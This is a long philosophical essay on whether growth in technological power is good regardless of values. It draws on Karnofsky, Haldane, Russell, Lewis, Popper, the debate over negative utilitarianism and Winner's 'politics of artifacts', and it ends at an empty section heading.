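# Expanding Technological Power Without Regard to Values, and Which Values to Preserve

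## What it means to expand power without regard to values

Value-neutral expansion means increasing what people or their successors can do, without favouring any particular use of the added power. Science, technology and economic growth let people do more of whatever they already want to do. Cheap electricity, for example, runs both hospitals and prison camps. Much of ordinary public life fits this description, since a ministry that funds basic physics or a firm that sells faster processors seldom chooses how other people will use the results.

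Philosophers, scientists and economists have argued since the 1920s about whether expanding technological power without regard to values is acceptable in the long run. The worry is that more power makes bad aims more harmful, and that aims have plenty of time to go wrong in the long run. Anyone who shares this worry has to say which values should persist, even though people still disagree about what a good future would be. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Examples include less suffering, freedom and the glory of one's own nation.

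### The world as a ship

In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares the world to a ship and describes what people on board might do to make life better for everyone. Rowing gets the ship to its current destination faster. It stands for advancing science, technology and growth, on the theory that nobody needs a specific plan for better lives so long as people keep gaining the means to do what they like. Karnofsky calls that gain "empowerment", and rowing in his sense is value-neutral expansion. Steering means heading for a better destination, which requires someone to foresee problems like climate change and act ahead of them. Anchoring means holding the ship in place or trying to take it back a generation or two, equity means working for fairer relations between the passengers, and mutiny means challenging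 whoever is running the ship.

Rowing has supporters who agree on little else. Karnofsky's list includes venture capitalists, libertarian-leaning economists and the World Bank, and he points out that governments do a lot of rowing through research funding and public education. He also thinks it reasonable to be suspicious of a theory of the good that flatters people who got rich by following it. A more serious problem is that greater wealth and better technology may not make people better off. Karnofsky finds their direct harms about as easy to think of as their direct benefits. Disease and hunger fall and people have more choice, but environmental damage and the risk of global catastrophe rise, and a family that saves an hour of housework may spend it competing for status. His *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)* defines empowerment as options and capabilities, and well-being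 as health, safety and fulfilment. He allows that more empowerment could mean less well-being.

So the case for rowing has to rest on how things have gone. Karnofsky puts the best argument for it this way: "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." The evidence is fairly strong but limited. In *Has life gotten better?*, he reviewed charts of the industrial era from Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics. Extreme poverty has fallen since 1820 and child mortality since 1800, and literacy has risen over the same period. Other measures are less encouraging. Suicide rates have barely moved since 1950, deaths from substance use disorders have risen since 1990, and he found no good data on job satisfaction or a sense of meaning.

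In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, the opening post of the series, Karnofsky counts 73 charts in Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that make the case for improvement, of which only 6 start before 1700. He guesses that life got worse when farming began, and thinks it very unclear what happened between then and the Industrial Revolution. This undercuts the claim that greater power has a long and robust history of making life better. The record shows only a couple of good centuries, and they were good only for humans. Karnofsky regards factory farming as the clearest case of industrialisation making the world worse. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) argues more broadly that the usual idea of progress ignores or plays down the scale of its side effects. If that is right, the favourable tally partly reflects what people chose to count.

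Karnofsky thinks rowing has made life better for the vast majority of people over the last two centuries and will probably continue to do so for at least a few decades. He does not think this record is good enough to assume that rowing will always be good. He is particularly worried about a dramatic acceleration in progress, which he would meet with caution rather than excitement.

He criticises rowing but favours steering, although steering has a much thinner record. Communism, which had a long-term destination in view, is the embarrassing example, and he knows of few if any clear cases in which people foresaw a development more than ten or twenty years away and successfully intervened. He favours steering because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are visible in advance in a way that earlier turning points were not. This is a little uneven, since he relies on history to judge rowing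 and then asks the reader to discount it when judging steering. But the two judgements are consistent if conditions really have changed, because a change large enough to make steering possible would also make the last two centuries a poorer guide to what rowing will do next.

### Three claims that people run together

The statement "Technology gives people power, and power is good" contains at least three claims, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

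One claim is that tools carry no values and only their uses are good or bad. Miller illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use for murder and another to peel an orange for someone who is starving. Philosophers of technology widely reject the claim, as Miller reports, though it remains common among engineers and the public. Even if it were true, it would not justify making more tools. If a knife is neither good nor bad in itself, whether it is good to supply ten thousand of them still depends on who receives them.

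A defender of value-neutral expansion has to claim that more power is good whatever people want. This claim is very strong because it covers every possible aim, and Karnofsky does not defend it. His evidence concerns what happened over two centuries as particular people, with the aims and institutions they had, became richer and more capable. Nor does that evidence isolate the effects of rowing. Karnofsky himself finds much of the improvement hard to imagine without civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid, all of which are deliberate attempts to direct power towards some ends and some people.

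The remaining claim is that growth in power is a final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake. Things with only instrumental value are good as a means to something else. The usual way to tell the two apart is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because it is good that their needs are met, which is good because it pleases them, until eventually the person answering has to say that this just is good. Similarly, a new power station is good because it makes electricity cheap, which is good because people can heat their homes, which is good because they are not cold and miserable. Most people would stop about there, but someone who holds that growth in power is a final value could stop at the power station itself.

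(Philosophers often write "intrinsic" where this distinction calls for "final", and the words can come apart. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, explain intrinsic value as value that depends on a thing's internal properties and final value as value as an end. A collector may treasure a stamp for its own sake because it is rare, and its rarity depends on how many other copies exist. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* is a well-known argument for keeping the two contrasts separate.)

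The view that power is good in itself deserves consideration. William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which the encyclopedia quotes as one of the most comprehensive, includes power along with pleasure, knowledge, friendship, freedom, peace and many others. But anyone who accepts such a long list has to weigh power against the other goods on it. People who treat growth as the goal itself, as some writers of the 2020s have done, need to explain how much misery a given increase in power would justify. If power is only a means, no such explanation is needed, and whether power is good or bad depends on what people do with it.

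### Two societies with the same tools

Two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, have the same machines and knowledge, and each has 100 units of effort to use per year. Each starts with 100 units of suffering from illness and bad luck, and one unit of effort can remove or create one unit of suffering.

Northland and Southland each spend 60 of their 100 units of power on their citizens' comforts. Northland spends another 30 on relieving pain in people and animals, and its last 10 on courts and open inquiry that can catch its mistakes. Southland spends 30 on producing cheap meat in crowded sheds and keeping a servant caste at work, which adds 30 units of suffering, and its last 10 on watching its critics. Suppose everyone's power then grows tenfold while their aims, and therefore these proportions, stay the same.

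| | Comforts | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Northland before | 60 | 70 |
| Northland after | 600 | 0 |
| Southland before | 60 | 130 |
| Southland after | 600 | 400 |

Northland can now relieve 300 units of suffering but has only 100, so it eliminates all of it and leaves 200 units of relief unused. Southland's suffering can keep growing as long as it can breed more animals. Total suffering doubles from 200 to 400, even though Northland has eliminated its share. Someone deciding whether to grant the tenfold increase, with even odds of it going to either society, should expect suffering in the society that gets it to rise from 100 to 200. Someone who counted only comforts or only power would see the same great gain in both societies.

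Increasing everyone's power in the same proportion can still make new things possible, if they require a minimum amount of power. Suppose it takes 80 units to watch every household. The 10 units that Southland spends on its critics are too few, so reformers can meet privately at home. After a tenfold increase, Southland has 100 units for this purpose, and reformers can no longer meet in private. The result may be value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future for an extremely long time and hardly anyone can revise it.

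The example holds people's aims fixed, but real aims change. Perhaps comfort makes people kinder, and Southland might have reformed itself as its power grew tenfold. Karnofsky's survey of the data shows girls' schooling catching up with boys' since 1870 and homosexuality becoming legal in a growing number of countries. But he dates the really brutal, factory-like treatment of animals to the 1930s and thinks it has mostly got worse since. Over the same period, then, people with growing power extended their concern to more of their fellow humans and treated animals far more harshly. Anyone who relies on aims improving by themselves needs a reason to expect future changes to resemble the growing concern for humans rather than the worsening treatment of animals.

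### What one might want to keep

Suppose a visitor could secure one value in Southland before the new power arrives. To address the sheds and the caste directly, she might choose a substantive value, a view about what makes an outcome good or bad, such as the principle that suffering is bad and people ought to reduce it. She might instead choose a protective value, such as the survival of the society or a limit on how far one group can dominate another. Or she might choose a procedural value, such as the ability of Southlanders to reflect on what they are doing and change course, for example through a free press and elections that the government can lose.

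Each choice can go wrong in its own way. If the visitor picks the wrong substantive value, or a crude version of a good one, her mistake may long outlive her. "As little suffering as possible" is a crude version, since a country with no inhabitants would meet it perfectly. Limits on domination would free the caste, but the free and secure citizens might go on eating cheap meat. Under procedural values, people might reflect at length and still keep the sheds, or Northlanders, equally free to change course, might argue themselves out of caring about pain. Karnofsky's only favorable comment on anchoring concerns procedural values. He sees some sense in asking for gradual change, so that people can correct course as they go.

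People who disagree about final values can more easily agree on protective and procedural ones, because these are useful means to many different ends. A hedonist and a monk can both want to be alive next year and free to go on arguing. But this agreement has limits. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods, and it leaves room to ask whether survival is worth protecting if what survives is mostly Southland. Securing any of these values also influences the future, including when people favour procedural values because they want to leave the outcome open.

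### Whether there is anything to get right

A moral realist can say that the Southlanders could be mistaken about the sheds even if every one of them approved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. The traditional, robust version adds that these facts are objective, meaning that they hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants.

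The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three ways to deny that there are objective moral facts. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that calling stealing wrong was like saying "stealing" in a tone of special disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, which is how an atheist regards claims that God loves us. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think those facts depend on us, as a diamond's price does but its carbon composition does not.

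Moral realism gives procedural values an obvious purpose, since a society that can reflect may discover that it was wrong. It also encourages the hope that cleverer and better-informed successors will discover moral facts, as they will discover new facts in physics, so the present generation can concentrate on expanding its power. Realism alone does not justify this hope. The successors would have to be able to know the moral facts, and according to the encyclopedia, realism does not guarantee this, since we could all be wrong about facts that do not depend on our minds. They would also have to act on what they knew, and philosophers still dispute whether a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it.

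Anti-realists can consistently try to influence which values persist. The claim that nobody should do so is itself a judgement about what people should do, and denying that any values are objectively correct gives it no special support. A non-cognitivist who hates cruelty can work against it as hard as any realist. She arguably has more reason to pass her concern on, because on her view there is no independent truth for later generations to rediscover if they lose it. But she can't claim that a society that stops caring about cruelty has made a factual error.

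In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of nearly 2,000 philosophers, cited in Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. A plan to expand power now and let wiser successors sort out the values assumes that there is a moral truth for them to find, which about a quarter of those philosophers doubt or deny. Even those who favour realism could think that the successors will miss that truth or ignore it.

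## Science, power and the relief of suffering, 1923–1958

The hope that people will sort out their values as their power grows is at least a century old. In *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future* (1923), J. B. S. Haldane presented a version of it to the Heretics, a discussion society in Cambridge. Haldane, a biochemist who had fought in the First World War, opened with a 1915 battle in which the men looked like servants of the explosions around them. He still saw little prospect of stopping research, because capitalists profit from it and nations want an advantage over their rivals. He therefore expected people to get the new powers whether or not they were fit to hold them.

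Haldane expected those powers to unsettle every moral code, and biology to cause the biggest shocks. He concluded that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe". He thought a new biological practice tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual. Milking a cow, for example, would seem indecent to someone who had never heard of it, but his audience thought it natural. He imagined ectogenesis, the growing of babies outside the womb, becoming accepted in the same way. In a fictional student essay that he set 150 years ahead, the first such baby is born in 1951, and by the student's time women bear fewer than 30% of the country's children.

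Haldane argued that morals must adapt because virtues are matters of degree, so a large enough change in human power can make a good action bad. Resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, and then it became a punishable offence. Patriotism became a danger to the world once nations had modern weapons. But the hygiene example shows less than Haldane wanted. Someone who cared all along about keeping her neighbours alive could praise resignation when nothing else was possible and condemn it once clean water could prevent disease. Only the conduct that serves her final value would have changed. So the argument supports revising rules of conduct, but it gives little reason to abandon the concerns behind them.

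Haldane acknowledged the objection that mankind armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He answered that applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people find them unbearable and end them. He argued that idealists had preached against war for centuries without success, whereas chemists and engineers had made it so terrible that nations set up the League of Nations. He conceded that persuading the majority might take another world war or two. If such a war ruined the chance, mankind would probably wait a couple of thousand years for another, which he considered negligible in geological terms.

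This mechanism can work only if the people who suffer, or others who care about them, can end the evil. War arguably meets this condition, since Haldane expected that in the next one nobody would be safe behind the front line. The animals in Southland's sheds do not, because their suffering can grow to any level without anyone in power finding it intolerable.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane the following year in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924). In the Greek myth, Icarus learned to fly from his father Daedalus and died of his own rashness, and Russell feared that whole populations would do the same. He considered only how science helps people satisfy the desires they already have, which is value-neutral expansion, and set aside how it changes their picture of the world. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is scarce, and their descendants, domestic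 dogs, overeat when they get the chance. People similarly carry instincts for power and rivalry into a world of factories and explosives.

Russell thought the gains went largely to those already in power. The telegraph let governments direct distant officials who had once decided almost everything for themselves, and railways carried troops wherever people disobeyed. Cheap printing favoured a few newspapers with large circulations. Leaders therefore gained more control over their followers, even where more people had the vote. Industrial nations used their rising productivity first to support more people, then to live more comfortably, and finally to put more labour into war.

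Russell concluded that science helps the holders of power carry out their purposes, so it does good if those purposes are good and harm if they are evil. That is hard to dispute, and Northland and Southland are an example. He also judged that the purposes of the powerful in 1924 were mainly evil, and that science was therefore doing harm. This judgement is much less convincing, because he never weighs the harm against the benefits. He mentions in passing that medicine had improved sanitation and learned to deal with malaria and yellow fever, which any such comparison would have to include.

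Russell's criticism of Haldane's biological hopes was more damaging. He observed that scientists who imagine a reform assume people like themselves will administer it, when in practice average officials do. A eugenic state might have prime ministers and bishops father half the next generation. If physiologists learned to control emotion through the glands, a state run by a few could give the rulers' children a disposition to command and the workers' children a disposition to obey. Haldane's mechanism would then fail, because people the state had made docile would never find an injustice intolerable.

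Russell considered whether the same science could make rulers kinder. He imagined a secret society of physiologists kidnapping all the world's rulers on one day and injecting them with benevolence. But he thought the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, because otherwise they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. He concluded that only kindliness can save the world, and that people who knew how to produce it would not do so unless they were already kind.

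This overstates the difficulty, since kindness comes in degrees. A mildly kind physiologist might want to be kinder, and even a selfish one has reason to prefer kind rulers. The dilemma is more serious for the rulers, who would control the technique and have the least reason to use it on themselves.

### Wisdom to match knowledge

Russell returned to the subject after Hiroshima, in a 1949 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine. In a passage from the lecture that appears in *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell (1953) describes a race between human skill about means and human folly about ends. He thought the species had survived so far through ignorance and incompetence, and that "unless men increase in wisdom as much as in knowledge", more knowledge would mean more sorrow.

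"As much as" suggests a measurement, but Russell gives no unit for wisdom. The Southland example gives the phrase one possible meaning. To keep the harm from the sheds and the caste at 30 units when their power grows tenfold, Southlanders would have to cut the harmful share of that power from 30% to 3%. Their aims would have to improve as fast as their power grew. This standard is too strict for ordinary harms, because greater power also makes more relief possible, but it is too lax for a weapon that can end civilisation, because one foolish use is enough, however small a share of a country's power goes into it.

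The history Russell cites is mixed. Farming brought slavery, absolute monarchy and large wars, and he thought it probably increased the sum of human misery, because the extra food mainly supported a larger population. Seventy years later, Karnofsky made a similar guess about early farming. Medicine had much better effects. Infant deaths in England and Wales fell from 80 per thousand in 1920 to 34 in 1948, and anaesthetics spared people much pain. Industry had raised living standards in Britain and America, but Russell gave most of the credit to democracy, trade unions and birth control. Without them, he expected industrialism to produce something like the regime under which the Pharaohs built the pyramids.

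In 1924 Russell denied that science had made people any kinder, but on this point he changed his mind. By 1953 he thought that cruelty in Britain had fallen immensely during the Victorian age, mainly because every class was quickly getting richer, and he expected the same across the world if war could be eliminated. If he was right, growing wealth can improve people's aims, which would give the supporters of rowing an explanation for their favourable record. But he offers no evidence that wealth was the main cause, and Victorian Britain also had reform movements and a widening electorate. The wealth he had in mind also reached all classes, and an increase in a society's total power does not guarantee that.

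Compassion was the value Russell most wanted people to keep, though he was almost ashamed to mention it because he feared cynics would smile. He linked it to intellectual honesty, since a compassionate person tries to see terrible suffering accurately in order to cure it, while a sentimentalist persuades himself that it is not so bad. A society that kept its compassion but lost free inquiry would therefore be bad at relieving suffering.

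### Lewis on power over nature

Russell's first condition for a stable scientific society was a single world government with a monopoly of armed force. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, had already argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that a world state would change only who held power over whom.

Lewis starts with the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive, which are commonly said to give "Man" power over nature. Sellers, owners and governments can withhold all three, and a passenger who pays to fly is no stronger himself. Aeroplanes and the wireless also make people targets for bombs and propaganda. Lewis concludes that what we call man's power over nature is a power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. He thinks this is true of all such power, not only of abuses that better morals would cure.

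This is too strong as a universal claim. A child vaccinated against smallpox is safe from the disease, and the doctor cannot take the protection back. Someone refused a new medicine is no worse off than before it was invented, unless he has come to depend on it. Lewis is right about tools that people can aim at one another and services they come to be unable to do without, but he gives no reason to think that every advance is one or the other.

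Lewis then argues that each generation shapes the people who come after it and resists the plans of those who came before. If one age gained the power to make its descendants what it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education, all later people would be weaker than that age. Even if they had marvellous machines, that age would have already decided how they used them. Only a minority within that age would hold this power, so Lewis foresees a few hundred people ruling billions upon billions.

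Most of what one generation hands to the next leaves later people stronger. They can use a library or a theory of electricity for purposes its makers would have hated. Lewis's argument, by contrast, depends on a technique that fixes what people want and whose results last. If later generations inherit the same technique, they can use it to change themselves again, unless the earlier one has made sure that they will never want to. Lewis is worried here about a form of value lock-in, which is a reasonable worry about that one kind of power.

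Lewis ends his argument with the motives of the people in charge, whom he calls the Conditioners. Earlier teachers also tried to mould their pupils, but they were bound by the same moral code they passed on. The Conditioners regard that code as one more natural process under their control. They must decide whether future people will have a sense of duty, and Lewis says they cannot appeal to duty in making that decision, because duty itself is in question. They cannot appeal to the survival of the species either, since they must also decide whether people will go on caring about it. They are left with only their own wants, which never depended on a justification. Their subjects' happiness would then depend on whether the Conditioners' kind impulses happened to be their strongest.

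Lewis's argument is weakest where it moves from being able to change a motive to no longer having it. Parents who could choose a child's temperament with a pill would base the choice on values they already had. Lewis replies that the Conditioners could keep such values only through confusion, since they would know what produced them. But knowing what causes a concern does not usually destroy it. A doctor who understands which hormones help her love her children goes on loving them, and that love can guide her when she decides what they should become.

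The step doesn't need moral realism if Lewis is predicting how the Conditioners would behave. People who believed in no binding values might follow their strongest impulse even if moral facts existed, and people who wrongly believed in objective duties might still feel bound by them. The prediction depends on a psychological premise, that anyone who gives up objective values has only impulse left. Lewis doubts that history offers one example of a man who stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it kindly. This is thin evidence, and Russell's example seems to count against the premise. In the 1930s Russell held that value judgements express desires, and he was still urging compassion two decades later, although he never had anything like a Conditioner's power.

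Lewis also claims that without absolutely valid values, nobody has any ground for preferring one impulse to another except its strength. Realism alone does not establish this, because realists can allow that a person's desires give her some reasons. An anti-realist can say that a person ranks her desires by what she cares about most after reflection, as someone does when he refuses a drink he badly wants. Lewis could call this reflective concern just another impulse, but it lasts and governs the others, so a Conditioner guided by it would be much safer than one who acted on whatever he felt at the moment.

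Lewis wanted to preserve the whole of traditional morality, which he called the Tao and found in Christian, pagan, Jewish and Eastern teaching. He accepted that it contains contradictions and needs development. He thought a legitimate reformer shows that a precept conflicts with another that its defenders admit is more fundamental. That approach would help critics of Southland's caste system if the local tradition condemned cruelty, but the defenders of caste could claim to be the true insiders. Lewis admitted that the line between internal and external criticism can be hard to draw. He had little patience with innovators who take one precept to an extreme.

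### Popper's proposal

Two years later the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper proposed what critics would soon treat as exactly that kind of precept. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he suggested replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness of the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. When suffering is unavoidable, as in a food shortage, he thought people should share it as equally as possible.

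Popper thought that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical. A person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, but someone who is already doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another person's pain, which utilitarians assume when they put both on a single scale. On that scale, the enjoyment of a large enough crowd could justify the agony of a man in the arena.

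Popper's other reason is political. People who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that hunger, disease and torture are evils, and they can check whether a reform has reduced them. Ideals cause more conflict, and progress toward them is harder to check. Rulers who set out to make everyone happy tend to impose their own idea of the higher things in life, so he wanted governments to reduce suffering and leave happiness largely to private choice and the help of friends.

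The appeal for help from someone in pain is a good explanation of why relieving suffering should usually come first. It does not show that happiness counts for nothing, but Popper did not need it to, since he was proposing an agenda for public policy. The agreement about evils is real but fairly shallow. Almost everyone thinks torture is bad, yet people disagree about how much freedom to give up to prevent addiction, or whether a hen's pain counts for much. Southlanders could endorse "the least avoidable suffering for all" and still keep the sheds running if they took "all" to mean all citizens.

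### Destroying the world to end suffering

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart took Popper's rule literally. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that some people would certainly endure if they went on living, so a ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would have to use it. The view that this is the only duty has been called negative utilitarianism ever since. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory.

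Haldane's point about scale applies here. "Minimise suffering" is an admirable rule for hospitals and famine relief, and it becomes alarming only when someone has the power to end the world. A society that greatly expanded its power and preserved only this value would be following the rule in the conditions where it leads to the worst decisions.

Popper can answer Smart's case because he put the rule alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and a ruler who kills everyone without asking them is an extreme tyrant. The case defeats the rule only when the rule stands alone. But anyone who adopts this defence has to say how the other principles limit the relief of suffering, and can no longer claim to have a single test for policy.

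Strict negative utilitarians have to answer differently, and Simon Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarians face a parallel case. He takes negative utilitarianism to mean that an act is right if no available alternative leads to less total suffering. For traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative leads to a greater total of happiness minus suffering. Some invented numbers show how the two theories can disagree about which act is right.

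| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives on | 1,000 | 1 | 999 |
| Everyone dies painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies painlessly and new beings replace them | 1,500 | 100 | 1,400 |

The negative utilitarian chooses extinction, and the traditional utilitarian chooses to kill everyone and replace them. If the only options are to replace people or leave them alone, the negative utilitarian leaves them alone, because replacement would raise suffering from 1 to 100. So under each theory, killing everyone is right in some cases where it is wrong under the other. Dale Jamieson described the replacement problem in 1984, and Knutsson finds that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's objection.

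The replacement case somewhat resembles what some utilitarians have said. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who favours the traditional theory, has written that humans should step down if wiser and happier successors could take their place, first genetically improved people and then artificial intelligences. Knutsson adds that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing anyone to achieve this, and may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind.

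A traditional utilitarian could answer that her theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson objects that nobody has said how to count possible situations. He also thinks killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone. Killing people to make room for happier ones has no such excuse. The comparison is partly fair, but it does little to justify what Smart's ruler would do. The vet's animal is in agony, while most of the people the ruler would kill want to go on living, and some would have suffered only mildly.

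Knutsson therefore adds that life on Earth is much worse than people suppose. He cites two experts who scored the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and pigs −2 and −5. One expert gave chickens raised for meat 3 and the other gave them −8, a gap too wide to support much of a conclusion. If the bleak estimates are right, they also create a problem for the traditional theory, because it would recommend ending all sentient life whenever the future held more suffering than happiness.

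Utilitarians have other replies, which they first developed for smaller cases such as a doctor who could kill one patient to save five. One is that killing is unlikely to be the best option in real life. This is plausible in Smart's case, since a failed attempt to destroy the world could leave millions of survivors in misery. Another is to judge acts by their consequences but advise people to deliberate by ordinary moral rules, including the rule against murder. Supporters of both theories can give either reply. The replies make a negative utilitarian less dangerous in practice, but she must still admit that it would be good to use a reliable and painless weapon.

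In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to revise negative utilitarianism so that it avoids a duty to end all sentient life, replacing the aim of minimising suffering with one based on needs. If people need to go on living, killing them frustrates a need even when they feel nothing. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* raises the possibility that knowing some people seriously advocate negative utilitarianism might itself make others suffer, which would give its advocates a reason to stop advocating it, or to reform it as Häyry does.

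Philosophers can accept Smart's objection and still hold views close to Popper's. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist describing themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family", and Knutsson lists both among the philosophers who have endorsed the destruction objection. Many suffering-focused views of the 2010s and 2020s likewise give suffering priority without making it the only thing that counts.

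Knutsson's parallel helps only in choosing between theories of this kind. A utilitarian who rejects the negative version because of Smart's ruler also has to explain the replacement case. Someone who thinks that killing people against their will is wrong, whatever it adds to the total, can reject both recommendations and still agree with Popper about what governments should work on first.

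## What to leave to later generations, 1954–1999

Russell treated machines as tools of whoever controls them. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued instead, in *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954, translated as *The Technological Society*), that people had lost control of their methods. He used "technique" to mean every method that people have worked out by reason and made as efficient as they can, including bookkeeping and propaganda as well as machinery. Ellul thought that once experts can calculate which method is most efficient, nobody really chooses any longer. A firm or an army that declines the more efficient method loses to one that adopts it, and the side effects of each method create a demand for others. He dismissed the advice to keep techniques and put them to better use because, in his view, efficient methods depend on one another, so people get the welcome ones and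 the unwelcome ones together.

But efficiency cannot settle a choice by itself, because a method is efficient only at producing something that someone has decided to count. Keeping hens in a crowded shed is efficient if the aim is cheap meat, but not if the hens' contentment counts too. People have also turned down impressive machines. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, for example, although Britain and France went on to fly one. Ellul's claim is most plausible where rivals would destroy anyone who fell behind, which was also Haldane's reason for thinking that nobody would stop research. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul concluded that particular choices no longer mattered much and that people needed to change their values as a whole, a conclusion that gives little help to a council deciding whether to build a road.

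### Whether machines take sides

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a machine or a building can settle who has power over whom. His most famous example is the roughly 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Drawing on a biography by Robert Caro, Winner wrote that the official Robert Moses built them low so that twelve-foot-tall buses could not bring poor and black New Yorkers to Jones Beach.

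The story is doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual and traces Caro's evidence to two interviews, one with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. Buses could also reach the beaches by other roads. The Canadian Centre for Architecture's *Talking About Devious Design* reports that historians of American planning reject the story, though scholars still tell it as a parable.

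Winner can make his argument without the bridges. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had achieved his aim of breaking the skilled moulders' union, because unskilled men could run the machines. The case also counts against Ellul, since McCormick deliberately chose the less efficient method.

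A new technology can favour some people over others without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while total production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Plant breeders supplied tomatoes that were tough enough for machine harvesting but less tasty. Lawyers for the farmworkers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting the complaint would mean giving up all research with any practical application.

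Winner also makes a stronger claim, that some technologies need a particular form of authority wherever people adopt them. An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government. He feared that if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, the danger of theft would lead governments to vet workers, tap telephones and perhaps declare martial law after a robbery. His claim is convincing for the people who control the bomb but less so for the rest of society, since France has burned recycled plutonium in its reactors since the 1980s and still has contested elections and working courts. Winner himself limits the claim, saying that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker.

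Few philosophers explicitly defend the neutrality of technology, and Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. In *Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill*, Pitt (2014) asks critics to point to the value in a blueprint of one of Moses's bridges. They can point to the height of the arch, but that is just one of many numbers in the drawing. Pitt adds that people disagree about what an object stands for. A university's football stadium means prestige to its president and a step towards a professional career to its players. And if manufacturers had responded to the bridges by selling lower buses, the bridges would have kept nobody from the beach. If critics mean only that the builders had values when they made their decisions, Pitt agrees but finds the claim trivial, because it is true of every human decision.

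Miller answers that an object embodies a value if a function serves that value, the object needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. A city bench divided into single seats by high bars meets these conditions if the bars' only purpose is to stop homeless people sleeping there. Miller also argues that the point matters because physical structures can remain after people's opinions change. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it, however strongly New Yorkers favour access.

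Pitt can accept nearly all of this. He can agree that the bars hurt homeless people while attributing the harm to what the city wanted. For anyone deciding what to build, the effect matters more than whether the value resides in the object or in the people behind it. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that any technology used on a large scale shifts the balance of possible outcomes and in that sense isn't neutral, which someone who believes objects are neutral has no reason to deny.

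This weaker claim is enough to challenge value-neutral expansion, because a policy with neutral aims can still favour some people over others. The think tank IEET observes that the neutrality thesis suggests a policy of free and open innovation that leaves users to determine the consequences. But a university that sets out to raise farm productivity without favouring anyone may still favour large growers if it develops a harvester that only they can use. The small growers who sold up could never afford the harvester, so they cannot decide how to use it.

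Russell's examples all favored people who already had power. A defender of expansion could reply that these biases cancel out over many inventions, since one machine helps large farms and the next helps small ones. That might be true, but somebody would have to check. The defender could also propose taxing the winners to compensate the losers, which is often sensible but requires choosing who benefits from the new power.

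Winner compares new technologies to laws and the founding of states, because people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a system and lose it as they invest money and form habits around it. If he is right, putting off the decision may leave later users very little to decide. But David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology*, also from 1980, that nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive.

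### How a machine can change a moral view

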